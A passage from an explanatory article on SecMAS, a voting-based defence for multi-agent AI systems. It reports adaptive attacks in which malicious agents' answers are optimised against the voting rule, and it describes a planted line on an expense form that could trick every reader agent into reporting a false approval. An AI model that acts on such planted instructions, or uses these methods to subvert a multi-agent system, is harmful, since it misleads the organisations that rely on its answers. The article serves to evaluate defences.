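with the same probability as before. Take two bad agents in ten and ε of 0.01 again. If the attacker's answer is very different from the truth, with *s* at 0.3, the limit is 0.73. If *s* is 0.95, the limit is 0.99, which is hardly a limit at all. "Pay $40" and "pay $400" may well be that similar to an embedding model, and the difference matters a great deal to the finance department.

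### Results against attackers who know the rule

The test covered 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each subtask went to ten agents, which ran six models between them, including three versions of GPT-5.6. The researchers made two agents in one group malicious. In their attack, a language model repeatedly revised the malicious agents' answers, using feedback from a copy of the system.

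The hardest version of the test gave the attacker the honest agents' answers, the manager's model and the exact voting rule. Even then, SecMAS produced a wrong final answer in only five of the 500 tasks, and never the one the attacker wanted. Another rule, which had several models grade each answer, failed in 90% to 94% of tasks, depending on the subject. When nobody attacked, SecMAS performed about as well as the other rules.

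This is stronger evidence than most defences in this field have, because the attacker knew the defence and optimised against it. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and the correct answers, helped to run the attack and judged whether it had worked. Claude Opus 5 checked the correct answers, but a mistake that Sol makes consistently could still go unnoticed. Wang, Chen and Gong also say that a stronger adaptive attack might succeed, especially if honest answers vary a lot in quality.

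SecMAS is secure only if *f*, the number of bad agents it assumes, is not set too low. When the researchers set *f* to 1 with two bad agents present, the system became vulnerable. Values from 2 to 4 all worked, with little effect on ordinary performance, so they recommend setting *f* to one less than half the number of agents, which is four for a group of ten. SecMAS also needs more computing, because a company has to run ten agents where it previously ran one.

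### Why honest agents can be wrong together

SecMAS assumes that the attacker controls a few agents and does not affect the others. But if the company replaced its reader agent with ten readers, a line planted on an expense form would reach all ten.

Suppose seven agents each have a 20% chance of believing the false approval. If their mistakes are independent, four or more of them will believe it about 3.3% of the time, so voting removes most of the risk. But if all seven run on the same model with the same instructions, they share its weaknesses, and a line that deceives one will probably deceive the others. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance of a wrong majority is still 20%, even though the company pays to run seven agents.

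Using different models should help. When Wang, Chen and Gong increased the number of models in their pool from two to eight, attacks succeeded less often. But those attacks came from agents the researchers controlled, so the result doesn't show how often the same planted text would work on different models. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public writing, so they may share some weaknesses.

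Using different models also doesn't help if they share a misleading source. Ten honest agents asked whether the form shows a manager's approval could all correctly say yes, even if no manager gave it. The finance department would need some of them to consult something the employee can't edit, such as the register of approvals. But if nine agents read the form and one checks the register and finds no approval, SecMAS discards that agent's answer because it is the least like the others.
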